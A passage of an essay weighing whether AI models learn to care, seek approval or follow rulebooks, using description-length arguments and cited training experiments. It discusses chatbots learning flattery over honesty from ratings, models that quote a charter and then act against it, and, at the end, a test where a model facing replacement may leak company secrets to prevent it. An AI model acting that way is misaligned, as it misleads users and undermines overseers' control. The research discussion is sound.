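To estimate the description length of each solution, the researchers trained networks on images in which they had shuffled every feature except one. They then trained new networks on full images, using training sets of many sizes, and tested how much each network relied on a clue by shuffling it and measuring the drop in accuracy. Both switches between clues happened at about the predicted training-set sizes. When the researchers varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermarks, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape with more data when there were more watermarks. The main discrepancy was that real networks switched gradually,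 using a mix of clues near the switching point.

This is good evidence that a network can track description length closely, but doing so did not reliably lead the networks to the general solution. With little data they relied on a crude shortcut, and with plenty of data they could abandon the general solution for a complicated one that worked only for the watermarks they had memorised.

The same could happen to a chatbot that learns from people's ratings. Suppose, using invented figures, that sounding sympathetic takes 50 bits to describe and needs 0.4 extra bits per rating, that caring takes 500 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per rating because raters sometimes misjudge what is good for them, and that memorising what each rater likes takes 20,000 bits but predicts the ratings perfectly.

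| Solution | Total for 100 ratings | Total for 10,000 ratings | Total for 1,000,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound sympathetic | 90 | 4,050 | 400,050 |
| Care about the user | 510 | 1,500 | 100,500 |
| Memorise each rater's tastes | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Care has the shortest total description length only between 1,500 and 195,000 ratings. If care itself took more than about 15,000 bits to describe, it would never have the shortest total. Collecting more ratings of the same kind helps care at first but later hurts it, because each rating adds to the penalty for ignoring the raters' mistakes. If the raters made no mistakes, care would need no extra bits to encode the ratings, and memorising the raters' tastes would never become the shorter description.

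Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large and varied body of data, reduces the number of bits needed to specify complex solutions in later training. A language model trained on millions of descriptions of people's lives may need only a few extra bits to aim at somebody's welfare. In the example, if pretraining cut care from 500 bits to 60, care would overtake the sympathetic manner after about 33 ratings. But pretraining also teaches a model about people's tastes. If it cut the number of bits needed to memorise those tastes from 20,000 to 5,000, memorisation would overtake care after 49,400 ratings instead of 195,000.

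A very simple solution that appears to work can be suspect because it is so simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades probably rely on superficial features. It proposes using a very low-capacity network to detect shortcuts, since anything such a network can learn may be too easy to be the real solution. Treating people well in every circumstance is also a hard problem, so if one very short objective predicts all of a chatbot's ratings, that objective may be something like "sound sympathetic".

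### Patchworks and compact algorithms

Arithmetic lets us check what produces correct behavior, because we know what a short general method for it looks like. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models as they completed problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity during a different problem, and recorded how the answer changed. In the model they studied most closely, the components identified this way accounted for 96% of the performance. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

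Each of these neurons responded to some pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the score of every number in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers being subtracted fell within a certain range. The correct answer, 158, got the highest score because many neurons each raised its score a little. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns a person could recognise, and called the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It was neither a table of memorised answers nor a general method for subtraction. It was also the main mechanism from early in training, so it had not replaced a general method the model learned first.

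An argument from simplicity would have given the wrong result here. "It subtracts" is far shorter than a description of thousands of neurons and predicts the correct answers equally well, but it is a poor guide to the mechanism. The counterpart in Ruth's assistant would be thousands of small tendencies, such as gentleness with the bereaved and alarm at slurred speech, whose combined effect is usually good for her.

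Networks can also move in the opposite direction, from memorised answers to a compact method. In 2022, Power and colleagues described small networks that learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The networks first got nearly all the training examples right while failing on new ones, then got the new ones right much later in training. This delayed success became known as grokking. Other researchers then traced how a general method formed inside the networks.

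Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn division in such a system, and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small networks found the general method before they could have memorised the examples, so there was no delay. Larger networks memorised faster, and beyond a certain size they memorised first and generalised later. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

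The time to memorise depended on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill, and was close to

12 × e^(11.1 × f)

passes through the data. At f = 0.5 this is about 3,100 passes, and at f = 0.1 it is about 37, so a network with five times the capacity memorises roughly 85 times faster. Yet spare capacity didn't by itself lead to memorising. Networks with far more capacity than the examples required still went straight to the general method if they could learn it sooner. The researchers also predicted that with enough data, no size of network would consistently memorise first, and their two largest tests fitted that pattern. What a network learns first can therefore depend on which solution it learns faster, even if a shorter one exists.

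On other tasks, networks learn a general solution first and then lose it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn. Each sequence came from one of D urns with different mixtures of colours. A network could memorise the D mixtures and infer which urn a sequence came from, or it could count the colours drawn so far, which also works for new urns. For intermediate values of D, the networks first behaved as if they were counting and later as if they had memorised the urns.

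The researchers predicted the change with a formula for the log odds of memorising:

a × N^b × ΔL − ΔC.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants a and b depend on the task, and b is less than 1, so the evidence for memorising grows more slowly than the amount of training. The penalty favours the simpler solution early in training, but the evidence for memorising can later outweigh it. Across this task and two others, the predicted balance between the two solutions correlated with the networks' behaviour at 0.98 or 0.99. More urns made memorising more complex and delayed the switch to memorising more than proportionally.

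A network trained on few tasks may pass from one kind of memorising to another. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. When there were few kinds of sequence, the networks briefly identified the kind of sequence from how often each symbol occurred, then settled on a better form of memorising that used pairs of neighbouring symbols.

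Varied situations therefore favour a general solution during training, just as they favour a general explanation when an observer studies the finished agent. This should help the case for care in language models, which train on an enormous range of situations. But a general solution captures whatever pattern produced the training data, and if the data are ratings, that pattern is approval. Variety also doesn't guarantee a single method, since the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied had trained on very varied text too. Song and Ye's networks trained repeatedly on one operation, whereas a language model's training mixes sums with everything else and the model has to answer them in a single pass, so partial rules that help immediately may be more likely to develop.

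### Why a large network can afford many rules

The pressure to replace rules with a motive also depends on how much room the rules take up. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models retained (*How much do language models memorize?*). GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, the earlier rulebook of 1,000 rules, which takes 106,000 bits, would fit into about 29,000 parameters. A million such rules would take about 29 million, or 3% of a network with a billion parameters. Song and Ye measured a lower capacity in their small transformers, 0.785 bits per parameter, at which the 1,000 rules would need about 135,000 parameters. Storing a rule in a working network may take more room than storing random bits, and the network also needs to recognise when the rule applies.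 Even so, these estimates would have to be too low by a very large factor before 1,000 rules took up much of a billion-parameter network.

When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers of their transformers, the networks memorised more, and the formula that best fitted them had a smaller complexity penalty. A bigger network may therefore be less likely than a smaller one to learn a short motive instead of a long set of rules, even if both train on the same data.

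But even a large network has limited capacity. Morris and colleagues found that language models memorise until they reach capacity, then memorise individual examples less as they begin to generalise. Developers train language models on far more text than the models could store, so storing a rule leaves less capacity for everything else. This favours compression, but replacing 1,000 rules with one motive would free so few parameters that it would hardly improve predictions elsewhere. If training does favour the motive, this is more likely because a model with that motive gives better answers in situations the rules do not cover.

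### From small tasks to motives

None of these experiments measured a motive. Marty and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers and images only 32 pixels wide, and they knew in advance which clues a network might use. Nobody has a complete list of the motives an assistant might have learned, and several may operate at once. The close match between prediction and result is strong evidence about which known solution a small network will learn, but it supports only a loose analogy to whether an assistant learns to care, seek approval or follow a rulebook.

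Measures of simplicity bias developed on small networks may not work on larger ones. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) examined CLIP models, which learn to match images with text and are much larger than the networks in most earlier work on simplicity. They adjusted the models in ways that should strengthen the bias towards simple functions. In one model, an established measure of the bias stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while a new measure based on coarse and fine detail in the images rose from 1.59 to 2.42. The best strength of bias also varied by task. A stronger bias went with better results on unfamiliar kinds of images, while more complex models better withstood deliberate attempts to fool them.

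Mingard and colleagues found patterns in standard image sets that resemble those in their seven-digit functions, which is some reason to expect a bias towards simplicity beyond toy problems. But they think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the simplicity bias of random networks. Those added biases could favour care, rules or neither.

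In an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith discusses the worry that AI systems' motives will also be a patchwork, a "complex tangle" of strange drives and heuristics that merely happen to earn high ratings. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current systems have strange motivations, but gives two reasons for caution about the argument. Human behaviour also comes from a tangle of heuristics and circuits, so a tangle alone doesn't make a motive inhuman. And pretraining on human writing gives a model concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early, which makes them more likely to shape its motives, although a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

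The comparison with people suggests checking whether the small tendencies inside Ruth's assistant, which might number in the thousands, all depend on a single estimate of how well her life is going. If changing that estimate changed what the assistant did about her tablets, her money and her grief together, it would have a caring motive, even if its parts were untidy. If each tendency responded only to its own cues, the assistant would have a set of rules. Her slurred speech would lead it to call an ambulance, for example, but nothing would connect that response to the others.

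## How many bits each explanation needs

If one estimate of how well Ruth's life is going guides everything her assistant does, something in the assistant has to determine what counts as a life going well. "Make her life go well" takes 21 characters, but spelling out what it means may take far more. Whether care is the shorter explanation depends on how much of that meaning should be counted, which depends on what the assistant already knows.

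### What a short wish leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program can state them. In one of his thought experiments, a machine called an "outcome pump" brings about whatever its user specifies but has no information about what people want. A user asks it to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine blows up the building, which gets her out but kills her. If he adds that she must be alive, she may come out badly burned, and if he adds that she must be unhurt, a firefighter may die. In Yudkowsky's view, every condition the user would need to add counts toward the length of the original wish.

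A machine with no other guidance could treat Ruth the same way. It might keep her pleasantly drugged, or hide her sister's death so that she never grieves. To exclude such outcomes, somebody would have to specify that both truth and comfort matter to a good life, how much of one to give up for the other, and when to respect Ruth's choices even if they are bad for her.

Nate Soares makes a related argument in the forum post *niceness is unnatural* that kindness has many settings, even in a mind that takes on other people's aims as its own. Such a mind could adopt all of someone's aims or only some, and weigh them heavily or lightly. Its patience could last for a day or for years. It also needs some way to guard against people who fake their needs, some sensitivity to particular kinds of cheating, and some balance between leaving people in peace and being their friend. Soares thinks people's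 particular settings came from details of human evolution, and that a mind with a different history would probably end up with others.

Specifying a setting takes −log2(p) bits, where p is the fraction of its values that count as kindness. If patience could take 1,000 values and only one counted, specifying it would take about ten bits. If half counted, it would take one. A hundred such settings would take about 1,000 bits in the first case and 100 in the second. So the list makes the description of kindness long only if few values of each setting count, and the ordinary concept seems to allow a fairly wide range. A brusque nurse and an indulgent grandmother could differ on every setting and still both care about the same child.

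### A mind that already models people

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a reply to Soares, argues that caring is a small addition to an ability that any social mind needs. Two people carrying a table across a room usually take the right ends without discussing it, because each can predict what the other would agree to. Even a servant who hates his master has to predict what the master wants. On this hypothesis, someone who cares about another person makes the same kind of prediction, but has one extra component that makes them value the outcomes the other person would like. For example, the essay's author has no interest in ball-jointed dolls but is pleased when a friend who collects them finds a new one.

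The essay accepts that human kindness also comes with complicated rules, which depend on our evolutionary history, about when people feel it and when they feel envy or fear instead. It says an artificial mind could do without these rules. If so, much of the detail Soares describes concerns when people feel kindness, and a description of the motive itself could leave it out.

The essay also raises difficulties for its own view. People may find it easy to imagine someone else's pain because their brains are similar. A language model doesn't have such a brain, although language models seem to predict people fairly well anyway. People also override young children's preferences, assuming the children will be grateful later, and cultures differ about when this is right. The assistant did something similar when it pressed Ruth to go out in weeks when she would rather have stayed at home. A motive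 to fulfil her preferences would have to refer to the preferences she will have later, or would have if she thought about it, and each refinement makes the motive longer to describe.

A commenter on the essay proposes testing whether a short computer program for kindness can capture everything that matters. Ullman and colleagues' one-line formula for helping is one such attempt, but it needs a planner and a model of the other agent's wants, which would take far more code. The test therefore gives opposite results depending on whether the program may use an existing model of people.

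### Pointing to a concept

Conditional description length makes this choice explicit. If w is the agent's world model and x is its motive, then

K(x|w) = the length of the shortest program p such that U(p, w) = x.

The program p receives the world model w as input, so the length of w doesn't count toward the length of p. If the model already contains a concept of how well a person's life is going, p only has to specify where to find it, not define it again. The agent's knowledge and motive together take roughly K(w) + K(x|w) bits. When two explanations attribute the same knowledge to the agent, K(w) is the same for both, so only the conditional lengths K(x|w) affect the comparison.

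This cancellation is fair for an assistant that can discuss medicine and grief, but not for a simple device that responds to a few cues. Such a device might need no model of people, in which case all the bits needed to describe the model would count against the explanation that the device cares.

Carlsmith estimates both the length of a concept and the length of a pointer to one. For the concept, he takes a network with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them, or ten billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty. He also assumes the network knows at least 10,000 such concepts, which seems safe because a large dictionary has about 500,000 words. Dividing ten billion by 10,000 gives at most a million parameters per concept.

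That figure is an average, so honesty could take more. The division also assumes that each concept has its own parameters, whereas a network may use the same parameters for many concepts. If we treat the figure as a rough limit, a concept could take up to 3.6 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. In the worked example with 1,000 situations, care had to take fewer than 1,634 bits to beat a plain table of actions. If the whole concept of welfare counted and took close to 3.6 million bits, it would exceed that threshold by a factor of about 2,200.

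The pointer is far shorter. Carlsmith supposes that a network has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, that could become goals. There are 2^50 different strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own 50-bit address, and an efficient set of addresses would average no more than that. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of the network's parameters.

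Carlsmith presents this as an aid to intuition and expects the details to be tricky. The calculation assumes that the network's addresses are close to efficient, that the intended goal has a pointer of about average length, and that the goal is a single entry. But "Raise how well Ruth's life goes" might need separate pointers to Ruth, to welfare and to raising something, or about 150 bits in all, which is still well below 1,634.

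A harder problem is that a pointer does nothing by itself. In a computer program, an interpreter reads the address and acts on what it finds. In a network, some weights must connect the concept of welfare to the choice of actions, and nobody knows how many bits that connection takes. Carlsmith thinks training may be able to reuse much of what already represents the concept, in which case the connection would take few bits.

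### Measured lengths

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures conditional description lengths for some abilities of language models. The researchers looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to a trained model's weights. They tried programs that contained a prompt, a set of training examples or additional weights, and they compressed any text in a program using the model's own predictions.

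Without such help, the models studied solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 typed characters, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.63 to 34.43 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The models needed programs of slightly over ten million bits to reach their best scores at following instructions.

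All these figures are upper bounds that include the code that loads and runs the model. Even so, they suggest that 50 bits is optimistic for changing what a real network does. The figures also depend on what the model has already learned. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on models that developers had trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any better than shorter ones of about that length. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the experiment didn't measure how many bits a motive needs.

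In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model learns from the feedback of another model, which judges answers against a list of written principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues replaced the list with one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). The largest models learned from it to be harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power. More detailed lists still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

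That principle has 27 characters, or about 27 bits at one bit per character of English. It can be so short because the model supplies the rest of the meaning. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the model interprets such a phrase using its training data, which may favour the perspectives that appear there most often, and that people may not notice this until the model is in use. The phrase therefore refers to the model's own concept of what is good for people. If that concept is wrong in places, describing the motive we wanted requires corrections, and each one adds bits.

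### The same discount for rules

If an assistant has learned a rulebook thoroughly, an explanation can point to the rulebook instead of writing it out, just as it can point to care. Arguments for the simplicity of care often use a pointer for care but count every rule in the rulebook. An assistant that has read about welfare has also read nursing manuals, legal codes and professional codes of ethics. If it had learned the rulebook of 1,000 rules as thoroughly, specifying that rulebook would take about 50 bits, the same as care, instead of the 106,000 bits needed to write it out. If the rulebook also predicted the assistant's actions as well as care did, description length would give no reason to prefer either explanation.

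The reduction is smaller for rules that no document contains. A rule such as "if her speech slurs, call an ambulance" can point to two existing concepts, slurred speech and an ambulance, and each pointer takes about 50 bits. A thousand such rules would still take about 100,000 bits, so care needs far fewer bits than rules that the assistant would have to store one by one.

No published rulebook gives the caring action in every situation, so anyone who explains the assistant's conduct by a rulebook has to add a correction wherever the two disagree. Forty corrections at 100 bits each would take 4,000 bits. Care's advantage over a rulebook that the assistant knows therefore depends on how often the rulebook has no answer or a wrong one. In those same situations, the assistant's conduct could show whether it cares or follows the rulebook, without any appeal to simplicity.

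Long rulebooks may also contain fewer distinct rules than they seem to. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to select the 14 most informative and robust principles from a collection of 185. The same method reduced 58 principles from Anthropic to 15. The 14 include principles named "Human Welfare" and "Proximal Benevolence", so that list isn't a pure rule set in the sense used here. Someone who shortens a rulebook far enough may end up with the caring motive as one of its entries.

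### How well a few principles reproduce people's choices

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tested how much of human judgement a short list of principles can capture. They used records of which of two language-model answers people had judged better. A language model read each comparison and proposed principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers' program grouped similar proposals, kept one from each group and checked how often each agreed with the recorded choices. A model then used the best principles to judge comparisons that had not been used to select them.

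GPT-4o agreed with ordinary human choices about as well without the principles as with them. The researchers therefore also reversed the records, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. They extracted principles from 65 reversed comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them. With 324 comparisons for each step, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles.

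A few sentences changed the model's judgements a great deal, but an even shorter description would have done better. The model's own answers agreed with 27% of the reversed choices, so "give the opposite of your own answer" would have matched the other 73%, which is more than the principles matched. Like the description of the ill-wisher who plans backwards, this one is short because it reverses something the model already contains.

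A single principle that matches two thirds of the choices also saves few bits. At 66% accuracy, each yes-or-no choice takes 0.925 bits to record instead of one. If the principle took 60 bits to state, it would need to cover about 800 choices before the savings equaled its length.

Later work has improved these results only slightly. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) refined the method and improved results in every setting tested, though by varying amounts. Choices between very similar answers remained difficult. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied lists of 30 principles to three collections of human choices, comparing a language model that read the whole list with a simple count of how many principles favoured each answer.

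| Result on new comparisons | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model matches people's choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority of principles matches people's choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Language model and majority agree with each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The last row shows that a list of principles doesn't fully determine what to do. The principles can conflict, and Clifford and colleagues argue that a language model resolves these conflicts partly from its own preferences. Models also differed about what the principles meant. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed about which answer it favoured in roughly 73% of cases, while a single model repeated its own judgement in 80.5% of cases when asked again. "Follow that document" is therefore a less complete description than it looks. If an assistant resolves conflicts in its rulebook by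 asking what would be best for Ruth, it has a caring motive as well as a rulebook.

These experiments don't show that a caring objective would match people's choices any better, because nobody tested one on the same records. Some of the unexplained third may also come from people's own inconsistency, which couldn't be predicted from any motive. Findeis and colleagues stress that several different lists may fit equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that anyone used the principles. In two of the collections, for example, "prefer the overly lengthy answer" matched about 57% of the choices to which it applied, though presumably few of the people choosing would have endorsed it.

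### Whether morality fits into rules

A better list of rules might close the gap, though some philosophers think no list could. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, held that rules cannot capture what a good person knows, and that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout, explains his argument from hard cases. People who disagree about such a case eventually run out of reasons, and one can only complain that the other just doesn't see it. If moral thinking meant deducing answers from principles, the case would seem hard only because neither person was clever enough to finish the deduction. So if some cases really are hard, moral thinking must involve something else.

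Jonathan Dancy defends a stronger view, moral particularism. As Nate Jackson explains in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, Dancy thinks that there are few, if any, true moral principles and that good judgement doesn't need them. It depends on noticing the important features of each situation. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of promises. Whether it is right to keep one depends on who made it, to whom, and what they promised, and there may be no reason at all to keep a promise to do something immoral. Tsu defends a version of particularism on which right actions have nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms.

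Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe someone who learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that it saved a life and judges it right, then learns that it caused many more deaths and judges it wrong again. Each new judgement follows from new facts. In Tsu's account, they also argue that people learn a word like "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. They say the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern people have picked up, even if it is as complicated as "has feature A, or feature B, or feature C".

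The philosopher Jay Garfield objected that a pattern people can learn should be short and clear enough to state, yet nobody has stated it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that people can learn patterns they cannot put into words. Tsu replies that they would then have to explain how people learn such patterns, and concludes that their argument does not refute particularism.

Neural networks offer at least a partial explanation, because they learn from examples patterns that nobody has put into words. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters stores 3.6 trillion bits, so whatever it has learned about right and wrong has a description no longer than that. McDowell could accept this, since nobody could consult a trillion numbers as a moral code. Comparing description lengths, though, still requires knowing whether the learned pattern has a much shorter description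 than the network itself.

If particularists are right, a complete set of rules stated only in terms of plain facts, such as slurred speech and unpaid bills, would be extremely long. But a definition of welfare in the same terms would also be long, because lives that go well may have as little in common as right actions do. The argument therefore doesn't favour care when both explanations have to start from plain facts.

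Counting bits also doesn't favour care much when both explanations can use concepts the agent already has. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that moral and other evaluative words resist definition in non-evaluative terms for general reasons that aren't specific to evaluation. If that is right, a mind that learns other hard-to-define words from examples could learn "welfare", "cruel" and "humiliating" in the same way. A rule such as "don't humiliate her" is then short. Such rules can still conflict, as honesty and kindness did over Ruth's surprise party, and a rule set needs further instructions for those conflicts. But a caring agent has to make similar judgements within its concept of welfare, such as how much a pleasant surprise is worth compared with knowing what her friends are planning.

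A real assistant's rules may be much simpler than morality. A reviewer of Dancy's book *Ethics without Principles* suggested that ordinary people might do better with a simple code even if particularism is true. Dancy rejected the premise behind this criticism, that morality is a device people set up for a purpose. But an assistant's rulebook is such a device, and the company that writes it may accept some wrong answers to get rules its staff can check.

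### What remains of the difference

The comparison depends heavily on what the agent already knows. In the table below, the figures for care use Carlsmith's rough limits, and the figures for rules are for a set of 1,000.

| What the agent already has | Bits for care | Bits for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the concepts nor the rules | Up to 3.6 million | 106,000, plus the concepts they mention |
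| The concepts but not the rules | 50 to 150 | About 100,000 |
| The concepts and the rules | 50 to 150 | About 50 |

An agent that starts with nothing might need more bits for care than for the rules. An agent that understands people but has never seen the rules needs far fewer bits for care than for the rules. Once it has learned the rules as a document, the two explanations differ by at most 100 bits on these figures, and it is uncertain which needs fewer.

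A simplicity prior would still turn a ten-bit difference into odds of about 1,000 to 1. But with pointers, the difference may only reflect how often the agent uses each concept, because an efficient code gives shorter addresses to concepts used more often. Suppose welfare accounts for one in 10,000 of the agent's references to concepts, and a particular rulebook for one in ten million. Their addresses then take about 13 and 23 bits, and the odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of care are just the ratio of those frequencies. If developers trained the agent on the rulebook until it came up ten times as often as welfare, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of the rules.

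The choice of language matters at least as much. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of branching questions. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for 31 principles that each vote yes or no, a tree that always follows the majority needs at least 2^15, or 32,768, end points, while one that follows the first applicable principle in a fixed order needs only 63, even if principles can abstain. In an ordinary programming language, either procedure takes a few lines. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made a similar choice when they measured programs in Python without counting its libraries, the large collections of ready-made code that such programs use.

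Carlsmith doubts that there is one correct measure of simplicity behind all these languages, and he is unsure when the constants that separate them matter. He often prefers to count a network's own parameters, which is less arbitrary. An experimenter could then look for the smallest change to a model's weights that makes it care about someone, and compare it with the smallest change that makes it follow a given document. The experimenter would need some way to tell whether each change had produced care or obedience to the document, and the model's behavior wouldn't show this where the document requires what a caring agent would do.

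Without such a measurement, we can only compare the estimates with the length of an interpreter, which is at least thousands of bits. Care's advantage of about 100,000 bits over rules the agent hasn't learned could remain if we switched between languages whose interpreters are close to that minimum, but not if we switched to a language with the rules built in. A 100-bit difference between care and a rulebook the agent knows is much smaller than the interpreter, so another reasonable choice of language could reverse it.

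## What language-model experiments show about learning motives and rules

Researchers can study whether a language model learns a motive or a rulebook without first agreeing on how many bits each takes to describe. They train a model on examples of good conduct that fit more than one explanation, then test it in situations where those explanations lead to different actions.

### Identical examples, different values

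After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model by training it further on example conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between the two, in which the model trains on machine-written documents about its specification, a text in which the developer sets out how the model should behave.

In the simplest experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about different specifications, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's specification explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic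 and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

"Prefer what is affordable" is about as short as "prefer what is American", so length didn't determine which value each model learned. The earlier documents did, much as Marty and colleagues would expect if earlier training makes some solutions shorter to specify later. People who think models can learn to care can point out that preferences about cheese generalized into a broader value. A sceptic could reply that the documents had already stated that value, so the model may have learned it as one more instruction. The result most helps those who suspect a proxy motive, because if the same conversations can produce two different values, good conduct in training doesn't show which value a model has learned.

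Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents and the conversations did more together than the sum of their separate effects. If T is the strength of the value in a model's answers, the test is whether

T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0.

Suppose a model favours American things 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the conversations, 60% with the documents and 75% with both. The combined effect is then 10 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate effects (75 − 55 − 60 + 50). Baines and colleagues calculated this difference for six models and two values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were too close to zero to count. Llama showed the effect only for American values,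 and Mistral-Nemo only for affordability. The researchers trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the materials, but their results suggest that the documents often changed the models' values on their own, without the conversations about cheese.

### A rulebook and a one-line objective

Baines and colleagues also built a test closer to the contrast between a motive and a rule set. A model acts as a dispatcher in an invented world of sea trade, choosing a crew for each voyage. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which states which crews qualify and ranks them first by who has had the fewest voyages that year, then by who has waited longest, and so on. They trained other models on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which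 following the charter and maximising profit both meant choosing the same crew.

When the charter and the rule "Choose the cheapest crew" led to different choices, GLM-4.5-Air, a large model, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on documents about profit. The models learned both about equally well, even though the cheapest-crew rule takes one line and the charter takes several paragraphs. We would expect this result if a model can refer to a rulebook it already knows, and it counts against the idea that training simply picks the shorter of two explanations.

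The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the two motives led to different answers and the answer given went against the documents. The model trained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, and the one trained on profit chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The learned motives were less fragile than this suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and so gave no evidence about which was right. If a profit-seeker chooses the cheapest crew 92% of the time and a charter-follower does so 10% of the time, each conflicting example favours profit by about 9 to 1. After 164 of them, an ideal reasoner would have abandoned almost any earlier opinion.

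People's ratings may not teach a chatbot to care, because most of them fit both care and a wish for approval. If raters reward flattery over honesty in even one conversation in fifty, those few ratings may be most of the training evidence that distinguishes the two motives. Talking to the chatbot might not reveal the problem. Answers from the charter-trained model that had switched to the cheapest crews still described and endorsed the charter about as often as answers from the one that hadn't, and they still stated a preference for rules over profit.

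In another version, the models learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens those that earn reward. Every rewarded answer again fit both the charter and the profit motive. Models that answered without first writing out their reasoning all came to choose the cheapest crew slightly more often than not, whichever documents they had trained on. This could be a preference for the simpler objective, but Baines and colleagues note that models may already lean towards profit before this training. A charter-trained model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

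The best evidence that models learn particular rules comes from a third version. Of the seven charter clauses that can decide a choice, the researchers demonstrated five in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. The models learned the five perfectly, with or without the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents only described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

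A model that had adopted the aim of following the charter would have applied all seven clauses. These models had apparently learned five rules and a weak tendency towards the rest, so training doesn't reliably produce the simpler aim of following a rulebook, even when the model already knows the rulebook. Someone defending care could object that the clauses are arbitrary and nobody could work out the last two from the first five, whereas an assistant that knows why Ruth needs her tablets can work out that she also needs her inhaler. The objection is fair, but it concerns what care would make possible, and this experiment didn't test whether a model would learn to care.

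### Five rules, with and without reasons

Li and colleagues tested whether reasons help a model apply rules in new situations. In their tests, a model handles a company's email and finds out from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges with a user, with no email, tools or threat of replacement.

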